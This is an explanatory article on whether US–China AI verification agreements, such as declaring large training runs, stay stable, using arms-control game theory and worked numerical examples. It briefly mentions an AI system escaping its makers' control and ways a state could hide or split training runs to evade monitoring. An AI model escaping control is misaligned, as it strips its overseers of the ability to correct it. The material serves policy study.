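# Stability of AI verification agreements when developers and states gain unequally

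## What an AI verification agreement is and who learns what from it

An AI verification agreement commits states or companies to limit or declare some AI activity and gives each party a means to check whether the others comply. Researchers take much of their vocabulary for these agreements from nuclear, chemical and biological arms control. As in those fields, an inspector who confirms that a rival is complying also learns how advanced the rival is, how it works and where it is weak. Some parties have far more to lose from this than others, so checks that seem even-handed may suit only one side.

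### Training runs and why a rule about them needs checking

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Meta. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists three inputs to a model, which are data, algorithms (the code that turns data into a model) and compute (the computation that specialised chips supply). A training run is the process that produces the model by computing over data. Developers may then fine-tune the model (adjust its behaviour) before putting it to use, a phase called inference. Large runs take place in data centres, which house the chips with their power supply, cooling and network connections. Harack and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the largest models needed tens of thousands of leading chips and hundreds of millions of dollars.

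Compute is the easiest of the inputs to regulate, because inspectors can count chips, whereas anyone can copy data and code and hide the copies. The size of a run is a product of four quantities:

total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of running time

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and achieves 40% of that speed. The chips perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days and about 0.9 × 10^25 in 25 days. A rule with a threshold of 10^25 operations would cover the 100-day run but not the 25-day run, although both use the same building and chips.

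An outside observer would struggle to tell the two apart. States watch one another with satellites and other intelligence, which arms controllers call national technical means because a state uses them without the other side's cooperation. These can show a data centre and its power lines but cannot reliably show what the chips compute. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that even a human inspector in the same room as a computer can learn almost nothing about its computations without special tools.

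A state that declared or slowed its own training while a rival secretly continued could end up worse off than with no agreement. Harack and colleagues compare the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better by both cooperating than by both defecting, but each does best by defecting alone. Repeated play can sustain cooperation, but only if each player can detect the other's defection and punish it in later rounds.

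Some treaties have no such checks. The great powers accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, partly because they doubted that covert violations would seriously threaten them. The Chemical Weapons Convention was delayed for decades until negotiators solved the verification problem. Harack and colleagues expect an AI agreement to need verification as the chemical one did, since a state that thinks AI may determine future power will not accept much risk of undetected cheating. Whether they are right depends on how much a state could gain from a single secret run, which nobody has measured.

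The rule itself has to be one that someone can check, such as "start no training run above this size without declaring it" rather than "develop AI safely." *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, treats turning a governance goal into a concrete, checkable claim as part of verification.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

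Monitoring is collecting evidence about an obligation, verification is judging whether a party has met it, and enforcement is responding if the party has not. In ordinary speech "verification" often covers monitoring as well, and Harack and colleagues use it in that broad sense. The narrower usage comes from arms control practice. Ifft stresses in *Witness for the Prosecution* (Arms Control Association) that governments make the compliance judgement at the political level. Under the major bilateral treaties of the United States, inspectors could report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". This restriction kept their visits less confrontational. It also made sense because a sound judgement may need more evidence than one team can collect at one site on one day.

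Enforcement can fail even where monitoring and verification succeed. In 2003 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported North Korea's non-compliance with nuclear safeguards to the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. Neither body had acted by the time Ifft wrote. Anyone judging a proposed AI agreement therefore has to ask who collects the evidence, who decides what it means, and who acts on it and how, since good sensors help only with the evidence.

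Harack and colleagues add that, besides catching cheats, verification deters parties from planning violations because they expect to be discovered, and regular checks let an honest party demonstrate its honesty. An honest party therefore has its own reason to want inspectors, provided that they do not learn too much.

### Declaring large training runs: a US–China case

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, sets out a reference case specific enough to test these ideas. The United States and China each agree to declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on covered chips, which are the types listed in the agreement. A run above that threshold is lawful only if its developer has declared it and monitors can follow it.

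Under the agreement, each country gets warning of what the other is about to do, and both may train models as large as they like. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a much stricter agreement, in which a coalition led by the same two countries would restrict the scale of training. Daley calls warning the weaker bargain but thinks it useful because it reduces the harm from surprise without requiring either side to stop.

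In rough outline, national law in each country would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records, which nobody can alter without leaving a trace. The two governments would jointly run a technical secretariat, which would receive narrowly specified reports of chip use and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence pointed to a breach, the secretariat would request managed access, which is a visit under agreed limits on what the visitors may see. The governments would have settled beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what follows from one.

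Older treaties offer models for the visits. *Verification and implementation*, a chapter of an online course on arms control, distinguishes routine inspections on a schedule, challenge inspections prompted by suspicion, and baseline inspections that establish an initial inventory. Daley's access on request is close to a challenge inspection. His comparison of reports with inventories would probably also need a baseline count of chips, because the secretariat needs an inventory it has reason to trust.

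No agreement of this kind exists. In 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, but the reports mention no inspections. After the November summit in Shenzhen, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported the newest step, an understanding that humans stay involved in military AI decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor this.

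### What each party would have to reveal

The rule implies minimum contents for a declaration, although Daley does not draft a form. A developer would have to disclose any planned run above the threshold, including its approximate size, when it will take place, and which machines it will use. Cloud providers and cluster operators would have to report how their chips were used, including chips they rent to others. Each government would have to vouch for the national stock of covered chips and open sites on request. In return, the secretariat has to show the inspected side what it collected and what it kept.

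Verifying declared runs is easier than showing that no undeclared run exists, which a state cannot prove directly. Harack and colleagues describe the usual indirect method, which relies on a country having a limited number of chips. The more of its computing capacity a government can account for, the less a hidden run could have used. If it can account for what 95% of that capacity did last year, a hidden run can have used at most the remaining 5%, plus any chips the government concealed.

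The rule concerns only a handful of very large training runs, but proving that nobody broke it requires accounting for nearly all the large computers in the country, most of which are doing permitted work. Daley notes that a single cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor has to learn something about each of these uses to rule out a hidden training run.

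Both countries have the same duties but may disclose different amounts. A state whose companies train above the threshold ten times a year files ten declarations, while one whose companies do so twice files two. The secrets also belong to different organisations. A laboratory worries about revealing its methods, a cloud provider its customers, and a defence ministry its sites. The agreement works only if all of them cooperate.

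### Compliance information and collateral information

Compliance information is what an inspection reveals about whether a party kept the agreed rule. In Daley's case, this means whether the run exceeded the threshold, whether the developer declared it in time, and whether the chip count matches the inventory. Collateral information is everything else the inspection reveals. The table gives an example of each of its four kinds. The first three draw on Daley's account of what a monitor might infer, and the last draws on a problem that Harack and colleagues discuss.

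| Kind of collateral information | What monitors examine | What the other side could work out |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the race | Dates and sizes of successive declared runs | How soon a laboratory will have its next model, and how big a step it plans |
| Technical methods | The workload of a run, to confirm its size | How the laboratory organises training across its chips |
| Military or industrial capacity | The national inventory of covered chips | How quickly the state could mobilise compute in a crisis |
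| Vulnerabilities | The location of chips, to match them with the inventory | Which sites to attack, physically or through a network |

Compliance information is not always easy to separate from collateral information. The two governments sign the agreement to learn about large runs in advance, so a single declaration is intended disclosure. But if an analyst uses three years of declarations to rank the two countries' laboratories, the ranking goes beyond what anyone needs to judge compliance.

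Whether exposure hurts the leader (the party ahead in AI capability) or the follower (the party behind) depends on what is revealed. Revealing technical methods probably hurts the leader and helps the follower, since the follower can copy what it lacks and the leader finds less worth copying. Revealing capacity can have the opposite effect. Harack and colleagues mention a state that bluffs about its power and that an inspection might expose. Similarly, a follower is worse off if its rivals believe it is close behind and an inventory shows that it is not. Revealing vulnerabilities can hurt either party, and governments have acted on the fear of doing so. According to Harack and colleagues, Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors in Iraq because he was concerned that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime.

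The seriousness of the problem depends on what the other side already knows. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues for more openness because frontier companies in both countries probably understand the industry's general technical metrics already, so publishing them would hardly shift the balance. That is plausible for industry-wide figures, such as how model capability rises with compute, but the argument does not extend to the inventory of a particular site or the workload of a particular run, which a monitor in Daley's case might ask for. Harack and colleagues note that if intelligence agencies had already discovered everything an inspection might accidentally reveal, the inspection would not harm the inspected state's security. An assessment of collateral information should therefore count only what the inspection would reveal beyond what the other side already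 knows.

### When an agreement is stable

An agreement is stable if every party would rather keep it than cheat in secret, leave openly or exploit what it has learned. A design can deter one of these but not another.

In Daley's case, a developer could cheat secretly by using a hidden cluster for a run, or by splitting a large run among several firms or countries so that no part reaches the threshold. Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on the gain, the chance of discovery and what the other side can still do about it. The worst outcome is breakout, a breach that yields a decisive gain before the others can respond. If the secretariat discovers a run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, it is too late for the warning that the agreement was supposed to provide.

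Better monitoring does little to stop a party from leaving openly, because that party hides nothing. Ifft describes a loophole in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that lets a country run a legal, peaceful nuclear programme up to the point where it could withdraw and quickly build weapons. A state in Daley's case could likewise declare every run, build up its chips within the rules, and withdraw just before the run that mattered most. It will stay only if losing warning about the other side and facing a response to its withdrawal would together matter more to it than the freedom it would gain.

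Exploitation is harder to detect, because a party can exploit the agreement while fully complying with the threshold rule on training runs. It may file its declarations and admit the inspectors while its officials in the secretariat pass what they learn to its laboratories, export-control office or armed forces. A party that loses out from this has a reason to withdraw or restrict access, so the agreement can collapse even if nobody has broken the threshold rule.

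All of this has to hold for each party separately. If an agreement is worth 10 to one state and 6 to the other, and the second could get 7 by leaving, the agreement is unstable, however large the joint gain. These values also change as one side pulls ahead or falls behind. A designer can't simply add inspections until cheating is no longer worthwhile, because wider access makes exploitation easier. Because of this transparency–security trade-off, a party that fears exploitation will grant less access, which leaves the other side less sure whether it is cheating.

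## How much monitoring an agreement needs and how much it can bear

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models the trade-off between transparency and security as a game between two states. For an agreement to be stable, monitoring must reveal enough that the monitored state cannot gain by cheating in secret, but not so much that the monitoring state gains more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. There may be no level of monitoring that meets both conditions, because the minimum needed to prevent cheating can already reveal too much.

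Scholars had usually attributed the scarcity of arms control to fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman think this explanation is incomplete, because a state can dispel that fear by allowing inspections. Their historical cases, from interwar navies to Iraq, suggest that states are unwilling to allow them because inspectors would see more than whether the state is complying.

### Two states, one of which may arm

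State A monitors and state B may arm. In each period they divide a disputed prize worth 1. A payoff in the next period counts for δ times as much as the same payoff now, so dividing the prize peacefully forever is worth 1/(1 − δ) to the two states together, or 10 when δ = 0.9.

A begins each period by either taking a costly action against B, which ends the game in conflict, or offering B a share. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict. If B accepts, it may secretly try to arm at a cost k. The attempt succeeds with probability λ, and everyone then learns that B is armed, because B wants to use its new strength in bargaining. If the attempt fails, B must incur the cost again to try again.

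At the start of the next period, A receives a signal. If B tried to arm, the signal reveals the attempt with probability τ. The signal never gives a false alarm. While B is closed, τ depends only on what A's satellites and spies can find. Opening up raises τ, but it may also improve A's prospects in a conflict and worsen B's.

Coe and Vaynman use "conflict" to mean an invasion, limited strikes, sanctions, covert action or a matching arms build-up. In the US–China case, it could mean sabotage of data centres, tighter controls on chip exports or an unrestrained race to train larger models.

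Without an agreement, B stays closed and tries to arm, and A either tolerates this or resorts to conflict (Proposition 1). A already expects B to arm, so B stays closed to hide everything else, which would help A in a conflict or let A offer B less.

The table defines each symbol and gives its value in a constructed example. The values are not estimates for the United States or China.

| Symbol | Meaning | Counterpart in the US–China case | Value |
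|---|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight of next period's payoffs against this period's | How much governments care about later years | 0.9 |
| k | B's cost of trying to arm for one period | Chips, power and staff for a secret run | 0.1 |
| λ | Chance that one period's attempt succeeds | Speed of a secret run, and the odds that it yields a useful lead | 0.4 |
| τ | Chance that A detects an attempt | Chance that A learns of an undeclared run in time | 0.1 without cooperation |
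| N | B's value from conflict once it has armed | Value of the lead that a secret run would bring | 8 |
| s | Conflict value that moves from B to A per unit of added monitoring | What inspectors could exploit | 0 to 3 |

Before B arms, conflict is worth 4 to A and 3 to B, so it destroys 3 of the 10 available. After B arms, conflict is worth 1 to A and 8 to B.

Without an agreement, these numbers lead to conflict under the test in Coe and Vaynman's online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Even if A offered B nothing, B could expect about 6.04 from trying to arm until it succeeded. A would demand at least 4, which it can get from conflict. These add up to about 10.04, but peace with continued arming would leave only about 9.78 to share after B's expected costs. A therefore acts before B can arm, so without a deal A gets 4 and B gets 3.

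### The floor

In a closed deal B promises not to arm, A makes B a better offer in return, and A relies on its own intelligence to check. If A catches B cheating, both go back to what they would do without a deal. Proposition 2 gives the condition for such a deal to exist:

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ −k + δλ × (N − P)

S is the surplus, the value the deal saves compared with no deal. P is what B gets if A catches and punishes it. In the example, S is 10 − 4 − 3 = 3, and P is 3.

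The left side is what B risks by cheating. The most A can offer B is the whole surplus, since A would abandon a deal that left it with less than 4. B loses this reward if its attempt to arm succeeds, because everyone then sees that it has armed, or if the attempt fails and A detects it. The probability of losing the reward is therefore λ + τ(1 − λ), and the loss is discounted by δ because it comes one period later.

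The right-hand side is B's temptation. With probability λ, B gets N instead of P, again a period later, and it gives up k for that chance.

In the example, B risks 0.9 × (0.4 + 0.6τ) × 3, or 1.08 + 1.62τ. Its temptation is −0.1 + 0.36 × 5, or 1.70. Monitoring deters B once τ reaches about 0.38, which is the floor. A's own intelligence achieves a τ of only 0.1. At that level B risks 1.24 to gain 1.70, so no closed deal is possible.

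The minimum level of monitoring is well below certainty, because B also weighs the reward it would lose. It rises with the speed of arming and the advantage arming would bring. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a limit of zero, since one hidden weapon changes the balance far more when the limit is zero. The same reasoning favours Daley's declaration rule over a strict cap on training. If both countries may train models as large as they like, a country that trains one secretly gains surprise and perhaps a few months. Under a cap, it could gain a model that nobody else is allowed to have, so a cap would probably need closer monitoring.

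### The ceiling

If A's own intelligence falls short of the floor, B can open itself to inspection. The condition against secret cheating stays the same in form, with the higher τ of an open B. But P may now be lower, because A may prefer to punish a B that it has learned a great deal about. Proposition 3 adds another condition:

1 + δE − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

E is the value A gets from a conflict with B while B is open. V is the value B gets without a deal, which is 3 in the example.

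This condition concerns open breaches by either side. B could shut out the inspectors and then start arming. A would know at once, but it would no longer be fighting an exposed opponent. In the example, doing this is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × (0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 3) = 4.4 to B. A could use what the inspectors have learned and start a conflict in the next period, which is worth 0.9 × E now. The 1 appears because B can break away only after it has accepted A's offer and the two have divided that period's prize.

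A deal has to give each side at least as much as it would get by leaving. The total is 10. The current period accounts for 1 and B needs at least 4.4 to stay, which leaves at most 4.6 for A. So 0.9 × E can be at most 4.6, and E at most about 5.11. Since A's conflict value started at 4, monitoring can raise it by at most about 1.11 before the deal breaks down.

How much monitoring that allows depends on how quickly monitoring shifts the value of conflict from B to A. Suppose each unit of τ above 0.1 shifts s units of value. With s = 2, raising τ from 0.1 to 0.6 increases the value of conflict to A from 4 to 5 and reduces its value to B from 3 to 2. The ceiling on τ is then 0.1 + 1.11/s, which has no effect when it is above 1.

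| s | Floor on τ | Ceiling on τ | Levels that support a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | None | 0.38 and above |
| 1 | 0.46 | None | 0.46 and above |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.61 to 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.47 | None |

At s = 2 and τ = 0.63, B would lose slightly more by cheating secretly (about 2.10) than it would gain (about 2.08), so it complies. Conflict with an exposed B would be worth 5.06 to A, just under the limit of 5.11, so A complies too. The band of τ values at which both comply disappears when s reaches about 2.1.

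The floor also rises with s. A will not keep a deal that gives it less than it could get by exploiting B's exposure. The more A learns, the larger the share it must receive, which leaves less to reward B for complying, while a successful secret attempt would still be worth 8 to B. Coe and Vaynman treat the floor as the same with and without the trade-off. This is a fair approximation when λ is very small, as they assume, but the difference is large when λ = 0.4.

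The ceiling exists because A cannot credibly promise B that it will never exploit the inspections. A would like to make that promise, but once it has the information, it may do better by using it. B foresees this and refuses access beyond the ceiling. If the floor is higher than the ceiling, A refuses the deal because it cannot tell whether B is cheating. The talks can fail this way even if neither side is hostile or irrational.

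### Why a deal always exists without the trade-off

When s is zero, B loses nothing by letting A monitor it, so it can keep raising τ until A is satisfied. Coe and Vaynman conclude that a deal is then always possible, however great the temptation to cheat (Corollary 2). Suppose B could quickly acquire a decisive capability and A could respond only slowly. If monitoring were perfect, A would learn of an attempt immediately and respond no more slowly than it would without a deal. The deal would therefore leave A no worse off, and until the attempt both would save the cost of arming and conflict.

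This result depends on Coe and Vaynman's assumption that each period is short, so that little arming can happen before A gets news and can act on it. In the model, this means that λ and k are small. The assumption matters a great deal for AI because if λ is large, B may succeed on the first attempt, before even a perfect signal reaches A.

If s stays at zero in the example but λ rises from 0.4 to 0.7, B risks 0.9 × 3 = 2.70 by cheating under perfect detection and stands to gain −0.1 + 0.63 × 5 = 3.05. B therefore cheats, and no amount of monitoring can prevent this once λ exceeds about 0.62. Protecting every secret would therefore not guarantee a stable agreement if a state could finish a decisive run between reports.

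### The same quantities in the US–China case

Take A as the government that checks and B as the government whose developers might start an undeclared run.

**Speed of a secret run.** The length of a period depends partly on the agreement's design. If the joint secretariat in Daley's case compared chip reports with inventories once a quarter, a 100-day run could be nearly complete before A knew about it. Weekly comparisons would divide the same run into about 14 periods, each with a small chance of success, provided that A could also act that quickly. The speed of detection and response therefore affects λ as well as enforcement. λ also covers whether the run is useful, since a developer may complete a huge run and find the model no better than its rival's.

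The **value of a lead**, N, is the hardest quantity to estimate, and the answer is sensitive to it. If arming were worth 8.5 to B instead of 8, the floor would rise to about 0.81 and the ceiling would fall to about 0.56, eliminating the narrow band at s = 2.

Daley allows that a large lead in frontier AI might confer a lasting and decisive advantage, which would mean a high N. Vaynman and Volpe, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), assume instead that the major powers will reach important milestones too close together for any one power to reshape the international order, and that uncertainty about how long a lead would last will discourage dramatic moves.

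*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a 36-month pause in AI development between a leader and a follower six months behind. If the follower secretly continues while the leader waits, it passes the level at which the leader stopped. But after the leader restarts, it is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The breach therefore benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example because a state can exploit it before either side builds such AI.

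According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), an agreement is more stable the less that defecting first improves a party's chance of winning the race, and the more the agreement reduces the chance of catastrophe. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the first condition lowers N and the second increases the surplus. But a state may discount the reduced chance of catastrophe. One reason to break an agreement, listed in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), is that the developer keeps much of the benefit while all of humanity shares the catastrophic risk. A government that reasons this way will find cheating more attractive than it would if it counted the harm to everyone.

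**Detection without cooperation.** Before any inspector arrives, τ depends on satellites, spies, public records and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. At the chip speed in the earlier example, 10,000 H100s would pass 10^25 operations in about a month. A threshold at that level would cover runs in data centres near the smallest size that satellites reliably find.

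Records also help to locate chips and identify their owners. Epoch AI, a research organisation, located facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies can presumably do better. But knowing where chips are or who owns them reveals little about what they are computing, so a secret run is less likely to be detected than the chips it uses.

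Better national intelligence is valuable even where it does not reach the floor. In the case of s = 3, where no deal was possible, suppose A's own means achieve a τ of 0.3 instead of 0.1, with the conflict values unchanged. Inspections then have to add less, so they expose less. The floor falls to about 0.55, the ceiling rises to about 0.67, and a deal becomes possible. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), which develops the theory further, explains that a state's own monitoring is not subject to the trade-off because A can collect such information with or without an agreement, so signing one creates no new danger for B. Technology that helps B hide has the opposite effect, since inspections then have to make up a larger shortfall.

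**What inspectors could exploit.** In the US–China case, s covers anything that would help A in a confrontation or a race. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* distinguishes information that inspectors pick up incidentally from information that is useful for both monitoring and spying. Limiting what inspectors see can reduce the incidental information, but it cannot remove information with both uses, such as the chip locations that A needs to check the inventory.

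Vaynman and Volpe believe that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses are so closely mixed that no one can verify limits without exposing vital secrets. In the model's terms, s is so high that no value of τ works. Their case is strongest for agreements about what models can do or how armies use them, because inspectors might need to see algorithms, training data and deployment plans. It is weaker for limits on the size of training runs, which a monitor can partly check by counting chips and measuring their use.

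Their assumption that leads will be short and uncertain is also in tension with their argument. Such leads make secret cheating less tempting, which lowers the minimum monitoring an agreement needs. An agreement might then work with monitoring too light to reveal very much. To show that no agreement is possible, they would have to show that even this lower minimum exceeds the most monitoring an agreement can bear, and they do not attempt to measure either.

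AI tools may also raise τ and s together. Daley warns that software able to spot a prohibited run in chip reports could also infer a laboratory's development schedule from them. B then has reason to fear data that looked harmless when it signed, including data that A has stored and can analyse later with better tools. The ceiling can therefore fall during an agreement even if the inspections don't change.

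### Where AI departs from the model

**False alarms.** In the main model, monitoring never wrongly indicates that a compliant state is cheating. In a data centre it might, for instance if a large but permitted job looked like an undeclared training run. Coe and Vaynman note that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results qualitatively, but a higher rate would make a deal harder to sustain because a state could be punished even if it complied.

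False alarms can quickly reduce the surplus. If each period of compliance in the example carried a 5% chance of a false alarm, and A answered every one with conflict, the surplus would fall from 3 to about 2.1, leaving less to reward B with and a weaker reason to comply. An agreement can avoid much of this loss by calling for managed access before anyone responds, as Daley's does. But the extra visits expose more information, which leaves less room below the ceiling. With a noisy signal, monitoring still has a floor and a ceiling, but the range between them is narrower.

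Both states in the model know every quantity except whether B has tried to arm, but Washington and Beijing would not agree on τ, N or s. Daley recalls that in early 1963, during talks on a nuclear test ban, Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert.

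If A thinks it needs a τ of at least 0.7 and B thinks it can safely allow at most 0.6, they will not sign, even if the true values would support a deal at 0.65. Political opponents of an agreement in each country have an incentive to widen the gap between these estimates. The model is still useful for identifying the source of a disagreement, because it separates doubts about whether monitoring would detect violations from doubts about how much it would expose, and these doubts need different remedies.

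In Coe and Vaynman's model, what A learns about B matters only if there is a conflict. The model therefore omits the case in which A keeps every rule but copies B's training methods, so that B loses something in each period of the agreement. This loss makes a deal less attractive to B than it is in the model, even if A has no wish to start a conflict. There is still a limit on how much monitoring an agreement can bear, but Coe and Vaynman's formula probably sets it too high for technical secrets that a rival can copy.

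**Private developers.** In the model, State B is a single actor that owns its secrets, pays for its arming and receives the gain. In the US–China case, a laboratory may do all three, while a government signs the agreement. The laboratory might start an undeclared training run against its government's wishes. Monitoring can deter the laboratory only if national law makes it bear the loss, because a company may care little about a surplus that belongs to the state.

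Who owns a site also affects how much monitoring an agreement can bear. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer where civilian firms with no security role own the sites and a free press already reports on public affairs. Private data centres for frontier AI in the United States are probably still risky to open, because the firm may hold the most valuable secrets of all, and the same cluster may also serve the armed forces. A company could reject access that its government considers safe, since a leak to a competitor harms the company without changing the military balance. The agreement can then include only as much monitoring as every party whose cooperation it needs will accept. The model cannot be used to decide who should bear the company's losses.

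**The cost of monitoring.** Coe and Vaynman leave out the budget for inspections because they consider it usually negligible compared with the cost of arming and conflict. Gan counts the resources spent on monitoring but leaves out the loss of security from transparency. This sets another minimum and maximum for monitoring. It must be intense enough to deter a secret advance within the time left to respond, and it must cost no more than either country gains from cooperating.

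In Gan's baseline, the floor at the start of the pause is about 0.032 detections a month and the ceiling is about 0.056. Doubling the cost of monitoring halves the ceiling, which puts it below the floor and rules out cooperation from the outset. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these figures can't be used to set a real inspection budget. But an actual agreement would face both ceilings, and the lower one would limit how much monitoring it could bear.

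At Gan's floor of 0.032 detections a month, the leader would discover a secret advance within the 12-month window only about 32% of the time. That is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a follower that cheated anyway, through miscalculation or because it valued victory more than the leader had supposed, would succeed about 68% of the time. Coe and Vaynman's floor has the same weakness. A government that wants both to deter cheating and to be protected if it happens will ask for more monitoring than either floor requires and will reach the ceiling sooner.

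The main model lets only B arm, but Washington and Beijing could both cheat, and each would have to give up secret runs and admit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman extend the model to this case in their appendix, giving each side its own speed of arming, temptation to cheat and level of openness. Monitoring still has a floor and a ceiling, and it is still possible that no level works.

A deal is nevertheless harder to reach, because a single surplus has to deter both states from cheating. Suppose in the example that A faced the same temptation of 1.70 as B, and that the values without a deal stayed at 4 and 3. Even with perfect detection on both sides and nothing to exploit, the two temptations would total 3.40, while the surplus would be only 2.70 after discounting. The parties would need shorter periods, and so a smaller chance of success in each, for any monitoring to work.

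Monitoring one state also affects the other's incentives. More access to Chinese data centres makes secret cheating less attractive to Beijing, but it may also give Washington more to exploit, so Washington would have to receive more to stay in the agreement. The same holds with the countries reversed. Coe and Vaynman show that a deal exists if this trade-off is mild enough for both states, but not if it is too severe for either. The two levels of monitoring need not be equal, so unequal inspection rights may sustain an agreement that identical rights would not.

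## Whether the leader and the follower both have reason to join

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states can freely divide whatever a deal saves, so both can gain from any deal that saves something. In practice, the leader may doubt that restraint would save it anything, and the follower may have no acceptable way to compensate the leader for joining.

In a constructed example, a race that ends safely is worth 7 to the leader and 3 to the follower. If it ends in a catastrophe that both share, such as a war or an AI system that nobody can control, it is worth nothing to either. With p as the chance of catastrophe, racing is worth 7(1 − p) to the leader and 3(1 − p) to the follower. An agreement removes the risk and is worth 6 to the leader, which gives up part of its advantage, and 4 to the follower.

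The follower joins at any p, because even a perfectly safe race would give it only 3, compared with 4 under the agreement. The leader joins if 6 is at least 7(1 − p), so p must be at least 1/7, or about 14%. If inspections reveal methods the follower can copy, and this moves 1 unit from the leader to the follower, the agreement is worth 5 to each. The leader then joins only if p is at least 2/7, or about 29%.

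If both sides put p at 0.2, the leader expects 5.6 from racing and refuses an agreement worth 5. The follower expects 2.4 from racing, so it gains 2.6 from the agreement. A payment of 0.6 to 2.6 from the follower to the leader would make the agreement acceptable to both. Such a payment exists because inspections in the example shift value between the two sides without reducing the total. At p = 0.05 the payment must be between 1.65 and 2.15, and at p = 0 it must be exactly 2.

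The two governments can reach a deal without agreeing about the risk. A leader that sees no danger would demand at least 2, and a follower that puts p at 0.2 would still offer up to 2.6. If the leader counts catastrophe as a loss of 7 instead of as zero, it would join the original agreement at a p as low as 1/14.

### Whether it matters who gains more

The example counts only absolute gains, which are what a state gets from an agreement compared with what it would have had without one. Relative gains are how much better a state does than its partner. International relations scholars disagreed in the late 1980s and early 1990s about when states turn down an absolute gain because their partner would gain more.

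Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that they often do, because no authority stands above states to protect one that falls behind. He expressed a state's satisfaction as:

own payoff − k × (partner's payoff − own payoff)

The factor k measures how much the state cares about the gap, and Grieco expected it to be larger between rivals than between allies. With k = 0.5 and p = 0.2, the leader in the example would get 6 from the original agreement and 5.6 from the race. But it values the agreement at 7 and the race at 7.2, because the agreement would narrow its lead over the follower, so it refuses to join.

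After inspections have moved 1 unit, concern about the gap also makes compensation harder to arrange. At k = 0.5, the payment must be between 1.1 and 2.1. As k grows, this range narrows toward 1.6, the only payment that leaves the gap as wide as it would have been after the race.

Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that the problem is serious mainly when there are only two states. If both care only about the gap between them, one state's gain is the other's loss and they cannot cooperate. When there are many states, a government that refuses a good deal falls behind those that accept theirs, so even one that cares about rank has a reason to cooperate.

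Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) explains why a state might object to another state gaining more. The states in his model care only about their own welfare, but one that gains more today may be able to use its gain to attack tomorrow. The state that would fall behind therefore refuses an unequal deal if war would do little enough damage to be a real option, but accepts the same deal if war would be too destructive for either side to consider.

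The US–China case is close to the one Snidal thought hardest, since two states have most of the capacity to train frontier models. On Powell's account, the outcome depends on whether a state could use a lead in AI against its rival without suffering too much harm itself. Nuclear weapons make a direct attack extremely dangerous for the attacker, which should leave room for unequal deals unless AI could disable the other side's deterrent. Cyber-attacks and economic pressure are less dangerous for the state using them, so a government might still worry about a smaller gap in AI.

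### Two models in which restraint pays

Advocates of racing to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, often assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this assumption and argue that it makes racing irrational. Rivals would have reason to attack an ASI project before it finished. A system able to defeat a great power would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions. A state that puts its survival first should therefore prefer that nobody builds ASI.

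Katzke and Futerman model the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to hold back if the other holds back and to race if the other races. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. These last two figures come from reading their table with the column player's payoff first, as their text requires.

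Let q be a state's confidence that its rival will hold back. Holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so holding back is better once q exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman believe that verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement. The conclusion depends on how much mutual restraint is worth. If it were worth 3 instead of 10, each state would need to be more than 50% confident.

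They also describe a case in which a state would race. In it, a US government is 90% sure that it could control ASI but sees a 20% chance that China will build ASI if the United States does not. If it regards Chinese dominance as just as bad as losing control, it accepts a 10% risk of losing control to avoid a 20% risk of Chinese dominance.

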